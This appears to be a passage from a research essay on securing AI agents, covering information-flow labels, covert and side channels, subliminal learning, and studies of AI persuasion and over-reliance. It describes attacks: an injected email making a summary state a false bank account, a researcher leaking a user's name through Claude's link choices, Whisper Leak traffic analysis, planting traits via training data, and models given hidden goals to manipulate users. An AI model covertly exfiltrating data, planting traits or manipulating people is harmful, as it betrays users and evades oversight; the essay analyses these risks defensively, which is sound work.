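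Hiding data in variables helps, as the FIDES results show, and so do narrower labels. If an email system has verified a sender's address, the address can count as trusted even when the body does not. Girrens and Wang suggest setting a separate requirement for each of a tool's inputs, so that a payment tool might accept an untrusted description but not an untrusted account number.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a reply and drop the labels of the rest. Costa and colleagues describe a method that picks out the messages that seem to matter and has the model answer again from those alone. The new answer can carry a less restrictive label because the model produced it without the other messages. NeuroTaint's question about neutral text is also an estimate of influence. These methods make labels more useful, but they can be wrong. NeuroTaint's 13 misses in 200 may be acceptable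 for an audit, but not for a system meant to guarantee that it stops every forbidden flow. Hiding data and labelling it more finely seem better to try first, since neither depends on guessing what happened inside a model.

### Deciding what may be released

Useful work often requires breaking the flow rules. For example, a company sends price lists to customers, and a programmer follows instructions from a public website. Security researchers call releasing secret information "declassification" and accepting untrusted data for a particular purpose "endorsement". The labels on the data don't determine when either is appropriate.

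One answer is to treat the user's request as the decision. If Ana tells the agent to send the price file to a named customer, and no untrusted text has entered the context, a policy can allow the message even though the customer isn't on the file's list of readers. Costa and colleagues note that a policy requiring only a trusted context allows such messages, since any release of confidential data then presumably reflects the user's intention. This approach works less well when the decision depends on the customer's email.

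The system can then ask Ana for approval, but frequent requests lead people to approve without reading. A digital signature on a document can help by proving who wrote it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a signature doesn't prove the contents are safe or correct, so the system shouldn't automatically trust a signed document.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that lets a model make part of the decision. FlowSeal protects a person's private records when other people ask that person's agent for information. Labels show who owns each record, and ordinary software intercepts every attempt to write or share something. When the software can't decide from the labels alone, it asks a separate model whether the proposed text discloses a protected record. That model does not see the conversation, so persuading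 the agent to share a record does not by itself influence the model's judgment.

Between 0 and 3.3% of protected items leaked across the tests. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. This is a good result, though not the guarantee that noninterference describes. The threat model excluded prompt injection, so the figures cover people who mislead an agent through ordinary conversation, not attackers who take it over.

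### The person who reads the answer

FIDES treats replies to the user as inconsequential and checks only tool calls, though Costa and colleagues say a developer can check replies too. Checking replies can help protect confidential information. SPA treats the screen as a destination with its own policy, replaces any item the user may not see with a redaction marker, and shows the rest. In the hospital whose assistant told a nurse about a neighbour's illness, a check like this could have withheld the diagnosis if the overnight copy of the files had kept its labels.

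Integrity is harder to protect, because an assistant that refused to display untrusted text could not summarise a stranger's email, which is one of its uses. But the rules no longer apply once the summary is on the screen. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the isolated model produce an empty summary without violating their policy. An email could in the same way make the summary state that a supplier has a new bank account. If Ana reads this and pays the new account herself, no tool call has broken a rule. The researchers excluded attacks that only alter text, among others, when they counted FIDES's failures.

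FIDES does attach a label to its final answer, so the software that displays the answer could warn Ana that the bank details came from a stranger's email. The warning would identify their source but not establish whether they are true. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, draws this distinction, noting that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. At Meta, nobody has reported an attacker or a poisoned document. If everything the agent read was trusted, its wrong advice would have reached the forum with a trusted label.

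## Covert channels and side channels

FIDES can stop an agent from copying a secret into a message to an outsider, but the outsider may still work out the secret by watching which permitted steps the agent takes, or when.

The problem long predates AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns. The customer wants the program to compute with the data without passing any of it to the program's owner, which Lampson called the confinement problem. He pointed out that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a customer whose program computes badly has the wrong results as evidence.

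Lampson described three kinds of channel through which a confined program could still signal:

- Storage channels are places that the program can change and an outsider can inspect, such as files. Some are hard to recognise. If a system stops anyone from writing to a file while another program is reading it, the confined program can signal by opening and closing the file, and it needs only permission to read.
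- Legitimate channels are outputs that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill for the service. The amount charged can encode data.
- Covert channels are features that nobody meant for communication, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed. The program can alternate between calculating and using the disk while another program watches for slowdowns. Other activity makes this signal noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through reliably as long as the effect isn't zero.

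Later researchers came to call storage channels covert too, and treated Lampson's legitimate channels as "information hiding", according to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*. They also began to distinguish covert channels from side channels. Szefer's *Survey of Microarchitectural Side and Covert Channels, Attacks, and Defenses* (2018) explains that the sender in a covert channel intends to communicate, whereas in a side channel an observer picks up information that escapes as a by-product of how the system works.

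### How to measure a channel

A choice among $N$ equally likely options carries

$$\log_2 N \text{ bits.}$$

A yes-or-no choice therefore carries one bit, and a choice among 26 links carries about 4.7. Ten such choices carry about 47 bits, enough to distinguish roughly 140 trillion messages. These figures assume that the observer sees every choice correctly. If not, the channel carries less. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the standard formula for the information that gets through:

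$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Here $X$ is the signal sent and $Y$ is what the observer receives. $H(X)$ is the observer's uncertainty about $X$ before receiving $Y$, which is $\log_2 N$ for $N$ equally likely options, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty afterwards. If the sender makes a yes-or-no choice and the observer reads it correctly three times out of four, each choice carries only about 0.19 bits.

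A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information,

$$C = \max \frac{I(X;Y)}{E(T)},$$

where $E(T)$ is the average time per signal and the sender picks whichever mix of signals gives the best result.

Noise and delay lower a channel's capacity, but a patient observer can still get the information. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, imagine a channel that sends one signal about every 17 minutes, with a quarter of the signals wrong. If the sender kept repeating the same yes-or-no answer, the receiver could be 99% sure of it after around five hours.

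### Spelling with permitted links

Anthropic bars Claude from fetching addresses it has written, which prevents it from sending out private data in them. Until July 2026, the rule still let Claude open links on pages it had already fetched. A website's owner can see which pages a visitor requests, and in what order, so the links Claude chose could reveal private data even though somebody else had written the links.

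Willison reports that a researcher, Ayush Paul, used this to make Claude reveal private details through its choice of links. Claude had access to memories of the user's earlier conversations, and Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The rule allowed each address, and no single address contained anything private. If a page offers one link for each letter of the alphabet, ten visits can spell a ten-letter name, and eight are enough to give every living person a different code.

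In Lampson's terms, this channel resembles the bill, because a visitor has to tell a website which page to send. It is covert in the later sense because the attacker arranged the signal.

Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following further links in the pages it fetches. An attacker's page can no longer supply the set of options, but the tool also can't read a website in the ordinary way, by following its links. An agent's choice of what to open can still carry some information. For example, a choice among ten search results carries up to 3.3 bits, although an outsider would need to see which result the agent picked. Rehberger made the same point about OpenAI's index of public addresses.

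### Why the Orange Book accepted slow leaks

The US Defense Department faced this problem when it set standards for computers that hold information at several levels of secrecy. Its criteria, which became a department standard in 1985, are known as the Orange Book. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives three thresholds:

- A channel that can carry more than 100 bits per second is "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. The guideline reasons that a computer hardly deserves to be called secure if it leaks as fast as a common device normally prints.
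- A channel below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most applications.
- The system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second, wherever possible.

The guideline allowed slow channels because many were part of the basic design of shared computers, and slowing them further would also have slowed the system for legitimate users. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a later US government guide, Gligor (1993) calculates the capacity of two channels in one operating system of the period. One, with a capacity of about 48 bits per second, used a table of files that programs could fill up. The other used directories and had a capacity of about 0.5 bits per second, which was acceptable under the guideline but still worth recording.

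A slow leak matters more when the secret is small. Gligor's guide says the justification for the thresholds "may be less than satisfactory" and compares two systems. One processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops and has a channel that leaks 10,000 bits per second. A spy would need more than an hour to get 0.2% of the images and would probably be noticed, so Gligor considers the threat negligible. The other uses 64-bit encryption keys that each last for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a key in under 11 minutes, so the key is exposed for nearly the whole session. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that system.

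The same arithmetic gives these times for secrets of different sizes:

| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 0.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| Ten random letters | 47 | 47 seconds | 8 minutes |
| A 64-bit key | 64 | 1 minute | 11 minutes |
| A 512-bit key | 512 | 9 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| One satellite image | 2.1 million | 24 days | 8 months |

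An office or personal assistant holds many short secrets, such as passwords, names and diagnoses. If each page took five seconds to load, the link channel in Claude would have run at about 0.94 bits per second. That rate would have been acceptable in most applications under the Orange Book, yet a ten-letter name would have leaked in under a minute. A limit on speed is therefore a poor safeguard for such a system. The total number of bits an outsider can collect, during one task or over many, matters more.

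Moskowitz and Kang make a similar objection with an extreme example. The first bit takes one unit of time to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Capacity is a long-run average, so here it is zero, but the channel still delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 units of time. They propose also judging a channel by whether it can deliver a short message of a given length within a given time and with a given accuracy.

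Proctor and Neumann go further and argue that most systems holding secrets at several levels should have no covert channels at all. They accept slow channels where secrets expire quickly, as some battlefield information does, or where the owner can put a price on the data and a leak would cost less than preventing it. They doubt that many security officers worry about how quickly data leaks instead of whether it leaks. They propose keeping data at different levels of secrecy off the same processor. Moskowitz and Kang think practical systems can never get rid of every channel, because useful features such as confirming that a message has arrived create new ones.

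Current US guidance is consistent with Moskowitz and Kang on this point. According to myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth*, which reproduces part of the government's catalogue of security controls, covert channels usually cannot be removed completely without a significant loss of performance. The catalogue no longer specifies a maximum bandwidth for these channels, and each organisation sets its own, as CSF Tools' *SC-31* shows.

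### Whisper Leak

This sort of leak requires no agent, tool or hostile instruction. McDonald and Bar Or showed in *Whisper Leak* (2025) that someone watching encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot can often tell whether the user has asked about a particular topic. The observer might be an internet provider, a government or another person on a café's Wi-Fi.

Many chat services send a reply piece by piece as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because each encrypted piece is the size of the original text plus a constant. Someone watching the network traffic can also see the time between pieces. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether these sizes and timings reveal the topic of the user's question.

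The researchers chose one topic, whether money laundering is legal, and used a language model to help write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version to each of 28 models 100 times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the size and timing of the replies, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

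Each classifier's score combines the share of target conversations it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Size was usually enough without timing. Scores were lower for Google's models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's (71% to 78%), possibly because those services send several tokens at a time.

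A real observer would have to pick out a few conversations from a great many. McDonald and Bar Or estimated that for 17 models, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, a classifier could find at least a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. They advise reading these projections conservatively. A classifier that raises no false alarms in 11,716 tries could still have a true false-alarm rate of one in 5,000, which would produce two false alarms for every conversation on the topic.

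The attack also requires the observer to be on the network path, choose the topic beforehand and collect training examples from the same service. The service must send its replies in pieces. McDonald and Bar Or tested only one topic with single questions, and mixed traffic on a real network might make the task harder. But their classifiers improved as they collected more data, and an observer who watched one person for weeks could combine many uncertain signals.

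McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. On models that were hard to protect, adding random text to each piece of a reply lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and adding fake pieces lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models they tried. After they reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft added random text to their models' replies. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably reduces the risk below a practical level for now, though better classifiers could change that.

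Whisper Leak is a side channel. The model answers an ordinary question, and neither the model nor the user is trying to tell the observer anything. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the model's text, because the leak comes from how the service delivers it.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the method and repeat it with smaller models.

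The experimenters tell one model, the teacher, that it loves a particular animal, such as the cat, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they train a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining answers. They never give the student the instruction about cats, but when they ask for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before this training.

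Nief and colleagues trained each student model on 10,000 examples, then asked it 50 questions 100 times each. Before training, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when the researchers kept its default opening instruction.

The effect was fragile. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on of extra numbers alongside it. Add-ons that were too small or too large passed on little, and the effect vanished when they retrained the whole model. The effect also depended on the opening instruction, which by default tells the model that it is Qwen. When they removed that instruction from the test, the rate for wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. When they told the model in both training and testing that it was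 ChatGPT, the rate reached 97.9%. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any setting. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, but this may not apply to every model. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works.

The signal seems to lie in a small part of the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains that teachers with different traits would choose different tokens at rare positions in a list, and that hiding those positions from the student mostly removes the effect. The paper also notes that the animal experiments can't show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or only the idea of the animal.

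Researchers disagree about whether the two models must be related. Cloud and colleagues argued mathematically that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. Their experiments did not show this effect between models with different starting points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, a model family from another developer. For instance, a Qwen student trained on output from an OLMo teacher with a preference for tigers named tigers in 2.6% of answers, down from 8.4% before training.

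Skills can also pass between copies of a model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that could count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated questions. A copy of the original model trained on those answers and became better at counting letters, though it remained far behind the teacher. Nemotron, a student from a different model family, did not improve, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

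But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the effect does not require the teacher and student to share starting weights, training data, size or design. Its experiments used models not yet trained as chatbots. In one of its two settings, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each token, which carry more information than the finished text. So using a different model as the student seems to help in ordinary conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that the effect won't occur.

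Subliminal learning fits neither of Szefer's categories neatly. In these experiments the teacher's numbers carry its trait as a by-product, as in a side channel, but they change the student rather than reveal a secret to an observer. It would become a covert channel if somebody deliberately used it to plant a trait or a hidden weakness in another company's model. Nief and colleagues raise this possibility, though their results suggest that the channel would be unreliable.

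The damage here is to integrity, because an outsider could influence a model that its owner trusts. Gligor's guide treats covert channels as equally relevant to this kind of harm. Filtering training data by content can't be relied on to prevent it, since the experimenters had already removed everything except numbers. A label recording which model produced the data would be more useful, because it would still apply after filtering.

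### What a policy can do about channels

No list of actions can cover these channels, because normal behaviour such as opening a link, sending half a sentence or writing a number can carry a signal. An approval prompt would not help, since a user who saw ten requests for pages on the same site would have no obvious reason to refuse the seventh. Recording everything has limits too. Gligor notes that use of a covert channel often looks the same as innocent activity in a record, and that a sender can encrypt the data so that nobody can discover afterwards what leaked.

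One option is to limit the channel's capacity, which Lampson suggested as a less demanding alternative to letting the customer dictate everything an outsider could observe. A developer can offer an agent fewer choices, send replies in larger pieces or add noise, but each measure has drawbacks, such as larger pieces making a chatbot feel slower. Limits also work badly for very short secrets. Picking out one diagnosis from a list of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and an agent that chooses among 26 links three times can convey about 14. Allowing it only two choices would keep it just under 10 bits, but an agent that can open only two links on a site is of little use.

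For such secrets, it is better to remove either the secret or the observer, because then nobody has to recognise the signal. An assistant that has no access to a user's memories while it browses unfamiliar sites can't leak them through the links it follows. A hospital could run its assistant on its own network, where an outside internet provider can't observe the traffic. A company that trains a model on another model's output could use only models whose traits it has tested.

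The remaining option is to measure the leak and accept it. This is reasonable for large files, for information that soon loses its value, and where the remaining risk is small, as McDonald and Bar Or believe it is for replies with random text added. The organisation should then state how long a message it is prepared to let leak, how quickly and how accurately, as Moskowitz and Kang propose. It should also repeat the measurement, because an observer can keep improving a classifier after the service has chosen its defence.

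## Advice that a person carries out

If an agent's summary of a hostile email includes a false account number and Ana sends money to that account herself, no permission gate stops her. The agent's maker might argue that the summary was harmless because the decision to pay was hers and she could have refused. Meta's spokesperson took a similar view of the engineer who followed an agent's wrong advice.

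### Words that do things

The philosopher J. L. Austin, in lectures published in 1962, distinguished three acts a speaker can perform with one sentence. Suppose a manager tells a clerk, "Pay this invoice." Saying the words is a locutionary act. Giving an order by saying them is an illocutionary act, as are promising and warning. If the clerk obeys, getting the invoice paid is a perlocutionary act. The manager has given the order even if the clerk refuses. The payment depends on the clerk's decision, but Austin still counted getting someone to do something as an act of the speaker.

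*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies this scheme to a model that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. The model produces the words, asserts that the meeting is at three and leads the user to rely on that claim. The paper objects to the assertion because anyone who asserts something presents themselves as being in a position to know it.

Philosophers dispute whether a model can assert, order or promise anything. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites Reto Gubelmann, and Zachary Rosen and Rick Dale, for the view that models can't genuinely perform such acts, however good their sentences are. It cites Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne for the narrower view that models may be able to assert things but not perform the other acts. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) discusses work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who think it inappropriate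 for a model to express feelings, make commitments or issue declarations, because it has no body or psychology.

The dispute matters more for promises than for advice. Even if a model can't promise a refund, a shop may be able to promise one through its model, as it can through a printed notice. The effect of advice depends on what the reader does, so Ana's money goes to the wrong account whether or not the summary was an assertion in the philosopher's sense.

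### Reasons, tricks and threats

Persuasion researchers mostly ask how speech influences people and leave aside whether it is action. Suppose an adviser wants a customer to move her savings into a risky fund. Showing her the fund's returns, including the worst years, is rational persuasion, because it offers reasons she can examine and reject. Falsely telling her that the offer ends tonight is manipulation, because it bypasses or weakens her ability to reason. Refusing to release her money until she agrees is coercion, because it restricts her options.

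*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) draws these distinctions for tests of Google DeepMind's models. It builds on El-Sayed and colleagues (2024), who classify influence by its mechanism, or the technique used. It checks a model's replies for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform.

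Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Robert Noggle thinks the manipulator induces a "faulty mental state", such as a false belief or a misplaced fear. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum think manipulation is hidden influence. Michael Klenk replies that manipulation is only sometimes hidden but always careless, meaning that the manipulator doesn't care whether the target ends up seeing good reasons.

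These accounts are awkward to apply to a model, since it's unclear whether a model cares about or intends anything. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) considers incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change people if changing them would earn it a better score in training. It counts as having intent if it behaves as if it were pursuing that incentive. Carroll and colleagues call a system manipulative if it does this covertly, whether or not anyone is harmed.

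Akbulut and colleagues likewise distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because it disrespects her ability to decide, and it does further harm if it succeeds and leaves her worse off.

All these definitions leave out honest mistakes. Nobody has reported that Meta's agent pressed, flattered or deceived the engineer, so under them its advice was no worse than a colleague's wrong answer, and a rule against manipulation would not have prohibited it.

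### Manipulative phrases and changed minds

Counting the manipulative techniques in a model's replies would give a developer a fair idea of the danger if those techniques were what changed people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues tested this with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, a choice of investments or a choice of food supplements. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side, while others read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards participants could back their view with money, for example by giving up part of their bonus.

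The researchers gave the model the same kind of hidden goal in two sets of conversations, and told it to use manipulative techniques in one set and not to deceive in the other. They counted techniques only in the policy conversations, where 30.3% of replies contained at least one when the model was told to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it was told not to deceive. Both versions were better than the cards at changing opinions on policy, with no significant difference between the two, though the instruction to manipulate made a difference on a few measures in finance and health.

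Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change of opinion, while disparaging other groups correlated with more. These tactics may not have caused the difference, since a model might appeal to guilt because the conversation is already going badly.

Results also varied by subject. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. However, the cards in the health test were unusually persuasive, which made the model look weaker by comparison. A developer therefore can't use a test about politics to predict how people will respond to advice about money.

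### Facts in bulk

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with skilled people and found a better predictor of persuasion. They ran four preregistered experiments, with plans published beforehand, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further the models moved it.

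| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | Models' lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had picked the topics and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the model and see what it would have written in their place. Their slight improvement could have been due to chance.

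The fourth experiment measured what people did by letting them give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence.

The models' lead came largely from volume. A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held a model to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. They changed speed and length together, so the test doesn't show which mattered more. The limits also cut checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across all the groups, the number of these claims closely tracked how far opinions moved.

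Rational persuasion is supposed to work only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell when their chat partner was making things up. Nobody can scrutinise 37 claims in a 14-minute chat, so a model can appear to persuade people rationally while giving them little chance to check its evidence.

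People may also resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which all participants received arguments from a language model, but some believed the arguments came from a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw no point in arguing with it.

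The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Fading matters less when advice leads to a single decision, since Ana only needs to believe the new account number until she pays.

### Eight weeks of hints

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to hold the conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to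 everyone. It argued only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs, and at most once per conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The researchers also estimated that eight weeks of covert argument would have moved a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and that the open conversation would have moved it by 21. The 1-point estimate could easily be zero, although a broader measure of attitudes did show a small effect. The 21-point figure counts people who switched sides, so it doesn't mean that Velez and colleagues' chatbot was more persuasive than the models in the British experiments. On the underlying five-point scale, opinion moved by about an eighth of the range, much as it did in Britain.

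The two treatments differed in how much of the argument people saw as well as in covertness, so the results don't show that covert persuasion doesn't work. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When it did mention basic income, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Adjusting for people who never saw the argument roughly doubled the estimated effect, but it was still less than a fifth of the open conversation's.

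A side experiment helps separate the effect of covertness from the effect of how much persuasion users received. Before the main test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot had an instruction, similar to the covert one, to present social media favourably. This shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for the eight weeks of hints and 0.36 for the open conversation. The topics and questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a slanted assistant can influence users who are already discussing the subject. Staying covert seems to weaken persuasion mainly by limiting how often and how fully the chatbot can make its case. Users who received the hints were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to recommend it.

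Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong laboratory results have not carried over to real politics. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, has similar doubts about influence outside the laboratory. The field experiment supports them on politics, because most people seldom raise political topics with a chatbot. Advice is different because a person who asks how to fix a database or whether to take a medicine has already chosen the subject and wants an answer.

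### How often people follow wrong advice

Researchers call it over-reliance when someone accepts wrong advice and under-reliance when someone rejects correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews ways of measuring both. A person relies on an AI appropriately if she can tell good advice from bad and follows only the good advice.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about physics, probability and logic, discussed five of them with an AI and then answered those five again. Some had an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, this assistant persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for an assistant that was always right. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the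 time and the right one 38%. The questions were hard enough that a pilot group did no better than guessing, so it was reasonable to listen to advice. But without feedback, five conversations with an assistant that was always wrong did not make people more suspicious.

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." Their 1,372 participants accepted faulty answers 73% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that people got about 46% of the problems right when they worked alone, 71% when correct advice was available, and 31% when the available advice was faulty.

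Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about tiny visual details in films, chosen because the AI nearly always got them wrong. In one study, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying 10 cents for a correct answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one made people consult the AI a little less and raised accuracy to 17%. They still did worse than people who had no AI and no money at stake.

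Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The inexperienced ones got 20% right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the share of wrong suggestions does not reflect a real product's error rate. The results suggest that a qualified reviewer, such as the engineer who approves proposed fixes at Dayos, may miss errors that she would have avoided working alone.

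Other studies give a better impression of people's judgment. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, by Landes, Francis and Everett, reports three studies in which people revised their moral judgments after hearing from a model. *Tailored to you* (2026) notes that these people seldom adopted badly justified advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes quiz teams as appropriately cautious and sometimes too cautious. The rate at which AIs misled the teams rose to only a little over 10%, even when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

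The quiz figure looks low partly because it counts only teams that had the right answer and gave it up, whereas the film and logic studies include people who had no good answer to begin with. The rates are compatible, because people who already know the answer often keep it. People who ask for advice are the ones who don't know the answer, and they tend to take what the AI offers.

Most of these experiments involve puzzles with little at stake, and people may take more care with their health or job. But there is some evidence that they act on personal advice too. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice. This advice wasn't deliberately wrong, and participants may have overstated how much they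 acted on it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. Some people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the model's messages word for word. The messages came with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. A few people later regretted sending them, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The most common severe risk, that of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers could usually see only the conversation, not what the user did next.

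### Whether the person's choice breaks the chain

There is a good case that a human decision makes a difference, and that treating Ana's payment as the agent's own would treat her as a piece of software. She can phone the supplier, ask a colleague or do nothing, whereas a payment tool can do none of these unless somebody has programmed it to. She may also know things that the agent doesn't, such as that this supplier has never changed banks.

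This argument is about responsibility, though. It doesn't show that the summary had no effect, because her decision can also be an effect of the agent's output.

How much a person's decision should count depends on how she made it. Landes and colleagues distinguish being convinced by a model's reasons from deferring to the model. If she weighs the reasons and finds them good, she has made the conclusion her own, even if it turns out to be false. But if she just pastes the model's message into a chat and presses send, she has done roughly what a harness does. Courts have had to consider similar cases, in which people obeyed machines mechanically. Most advice falls somewhere between being convinced and deferring, because the reader checks what she can and trusts the rest.

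Nobody can be sure what Ana will do, but a developer whose product gives the same wrong answer to 10,000 people can be nearly certain that many will follow it. If the rate were anything like the 48% that Jones and colleagues measured without feedback, thousands would. Each person chooses freely, but the total is still predictable, and a developer who knows this can't reasonably assume that readers will catch the mistakes.

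A human decision works as a safeguard when the person has some source of information besides the advice. Feedback more than halved the success of the assistant that was always wrong. A second person who reads only the same advice adds much less protection.

### Whether all speech becomes governable

If advice counts as an action because someone may follow it, then textbooks, newspaper columns and tips from friends seem to count too. A scheme that requires permission for actions would then require it for almost everything anyone says. Companies would probably make their models refuse to discuss medicine, law or money, and people who can't afford a professional would lose the most. The evidence from Velez and colleagues also suggests that much of the speech the scheme restricted would have had almost no effect anyway.

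This is a strong argument against requiring permission for each piece of advice. It is weaker against other controls, such as testing a model before release, keeping records, showing where a claim came from or holding a company liable for careless errors. Societies apply some of these to pharmacists and financial advisers without regulating conversation in general. It is harder to decide which advice should be subject to them, and there are at least three possible tests.

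A company could sort advice by how serious or lasting the harm from a mistake would be, and take more care where the stakes are higher. Dayos already sorts its agent's tasks this way. An answer about the dose of a drug would then need more checking than one about a film. However, a developer can see the topic of an answer but often not how it will be used. Whoever set up Meta's agent may not have foreseen that an answer on a forum could expose user data.

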